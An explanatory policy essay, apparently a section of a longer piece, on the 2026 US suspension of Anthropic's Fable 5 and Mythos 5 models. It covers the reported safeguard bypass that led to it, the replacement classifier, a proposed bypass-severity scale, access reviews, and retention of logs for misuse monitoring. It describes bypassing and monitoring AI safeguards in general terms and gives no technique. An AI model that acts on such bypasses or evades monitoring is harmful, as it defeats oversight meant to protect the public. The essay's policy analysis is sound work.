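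The government used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in the use of export controls against advanced AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some defenders, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

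The government has explained very little in public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence and understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

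Anthropic objected to both this evidence and the procedure. It argued that a narrow bypass shouldn't lead to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, since every company's safeguards have such weaknesses and the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law requiring a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

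The government also has a reasonable case. Only the safeguards separated Fable from Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. A broad bypass would have given that ability to anyone with an account. On 12 June the government may not have known whether the technique would stay narrow, and a short suspension does much less harm than a wave of attacks on hospitals or banks. But that argument weakens with each day of testing, and the suspension lasted until the end of the month.

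The order also didn't fit the reported problem very well. A bypass works equally well for Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users didn't need a bypass because their cybersecurity safeguards had already been lifted. Including Mythos makes more sense if the government was worried about foreigners having the capability at all, but it hasn't published its reasoning.

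On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 US organisations (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026), which Infosecurity Magazine describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Fable, which has more vetoes, stayed offline (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). So for a few days people could use only the version with fewer vetoes. The government knew who the Mythos users were and was relying on vetting them instead of on the monitor.

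### The classifier that came with Fable's return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about Fable's restrictions.

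Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it gives little idea of how well the classifier would stop a different one.

The new classifier's benefit is hard to see if Anthropic's tests are right. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the attack, someone who tries the Amazon technique may get much the same result from a cheaper model. The classifier could still be worthwhile if it also catches more dangerous variations that only Fable could carry out.

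CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department, after weeks of negotiation, to deploy the models with new guardrails. The government gained some assurance, and Anthropic got its product back. Programmers, who had no part in the negotiations, can use Fable again but now encounter false positives as a result of the agreement.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It will report significant bypasses and share the safeguards it builds in response. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested the old and new versions of Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic says the center considers them extraordinarily strong. Outside testing is useful because the company has a stake in the result, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's summary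 of the tests.

To avoid another dispute of this kind, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft rates a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. An agreed scale would at least give both sides specific criteria to argue over. But the companies writing it sell the models whose bypasses it would rate, so a government would be wise to check the scores itself.

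### When the government is the customer or the reviewer

A government may also want a veto lifted for its own use. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply the US defence department, it said it would keep full discretion over its safety systems. By OpenAI's account, the department has to ask it to change a veto, like any other customer. But the US government can take a supplier's best models offline, so a company may find it hard to refuse the department even if the contract allows it to.

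Anthropic accepts applications from government red teams, but in October its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed mainly serving military, intelligence or police customers as one reason for turning an organisation away. The company thinks such customers are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. It also considers whether someone could legally force an organisation to hand over its access.

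For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every new organisation together with the US government. Officials may know about threats that Anthropic doesn't, and they have good reason to protect the power grid. But a European grid operator that wants to test its own systems by attacking them now needs a review in which a foreign government takes part. After ENISA's experience in June, it might reasonably worry about losing access for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for the models they already use, so the arrangement is easiest for organisations that joined early.

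### Thirty days of records

Nobody can properly review a veto without some record of the exchange. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's *Covered Models* required the company to keep all prompts to Mythos-class models and their replies for at least 30 days. Until then, many businesses had used Claude under zero data retention, meaning the provider didn't store their text.

Anthropic's main reason was that some attacks, such as repeated rewordings of one prompt or a break-in spread over several accounts, can be detected only by looking across many requests, which a monitor can't do if it discards everything after each reply.

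Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the records by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

A false positive can therefore reduce the user's privacy as well as block an answer. Suppose a hospital asks two harmless questions about patients, one on diet and one on poisoning, and the monitor wrongly flags the second. An Anthropic reviewer may read the poisoning question, and the company may keep it longer than the diet question.

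Many companies wouldn't accept the rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff. In September Anthropic announced a replacement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The records can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the text. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention.

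Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to review the alerts, so a regulated firm's security team will have to staff the queue. This should work well against thieves who use stolen passwords, because the firm wants to catch them. It works much less well if the firm's managers are behind the misuse, because the alerts go to the people responsible.

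OpenAI's similar system leaves the company more power to act. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that staff see an alert's category and severity but not the text, and can use these to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who disagrees with the decision can appeal and share the relevant text. This protects privacy, but reviewers see only what the customer chooses to send, so a guilty customer will leave out the worst parts. Appealing may also require an innocent customer to disclose some confidential text to prove its case.

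By default, OpenAI stores logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval to keep their text out of them. OpenAI can withdraw that approval for particular models and customers if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It notifies the customer in writing, and its staff may then read the exchanges that its classifiers flag.

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme lifts some vetoes for its members and normally requires them to allow data retention in return, which is a fair exchange. But organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for their own work without allowing retention, which leaves Anthropic with fewer records for spotting misuse even though fewer vetoes apply. The risk may be acceptable because these are mostly large regulated companies with their own security teams, but Anthropic will depend heavily on having chosen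 them well.

The unalterable log also shows only who read a customer's conversations. Anthropic's public terms describe no similar record of who approved or rejected an exemption, or why. Applicants can download a copy of their application and the terms they accepted, but an outside auditor would also need the reasons for the decision.

### Separate reviewers and exemptions that expire

Anthropic itself writes the policy, grants the exceptions and hears the complaints. Its Safeguards Team sends the approval letter and has good reason to be careful, since people will blame it for a successful attack but seldom notice a wrongly rejected researcher. A sales team would have reason to be lenient, especially with a large customer. A separate group that answers to neither team could judge applications more evenly.

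It could also find bad rules. If 300 of 1,000 hospitals need an exception for the same harmless task, the company should change the policy instead of processing each application, though the people who wrote the policy may be slow to see this.

An independent reviewer, however, will usually know less about the classifier and current attacks. Reviews also take longer when more people are involved, and the tier that Anthropic reviews with the government is the only one without a target time. Events in June showed that an outside authority's remedy can also be a poor fit for its evidence. For Defense Access, where Anthropic aims to decide in two days, having a separate group check a sample of decisions afterwards would be more practical. Involving a separate group from the start makes more sense for appeals and for the few exemptions that lift nearly everything, because mistakes there do more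 harm and there are few cases to review.

The case for exemptions that expire is stronger. Neither the approval letter nor the current terms give an end date, so an exemption seems to last until Anthropic withdraws it. But people change jobs, and companies get new owners or take up different work. Suppose 1,000 organisations have exemptions and 5% of those that still qualify stop qualifying each year. After three years without checks, about 143 would have exemptions they no longer qualify for. With yearly renewals spread evenly over the year, the number at any time would be about 25. If each renewal took two hours, the work would occupy roughly one full-time employee.

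Anthropic already applies this reasoning to API keys, the codes that let a program use the model. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access allows them only if they expire within seven days, and after that it won't allow them at all. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but it doesn't help when the approved organisation itself has changed.

Renewals would be hardest on small teams, which have the least time for paperwork, and losing an exemption during a cyberattack could be damaging. Anthropic could avoid most of these problems by sending reminders and keeping exemptions in place while it reviews renewals submitted on time.
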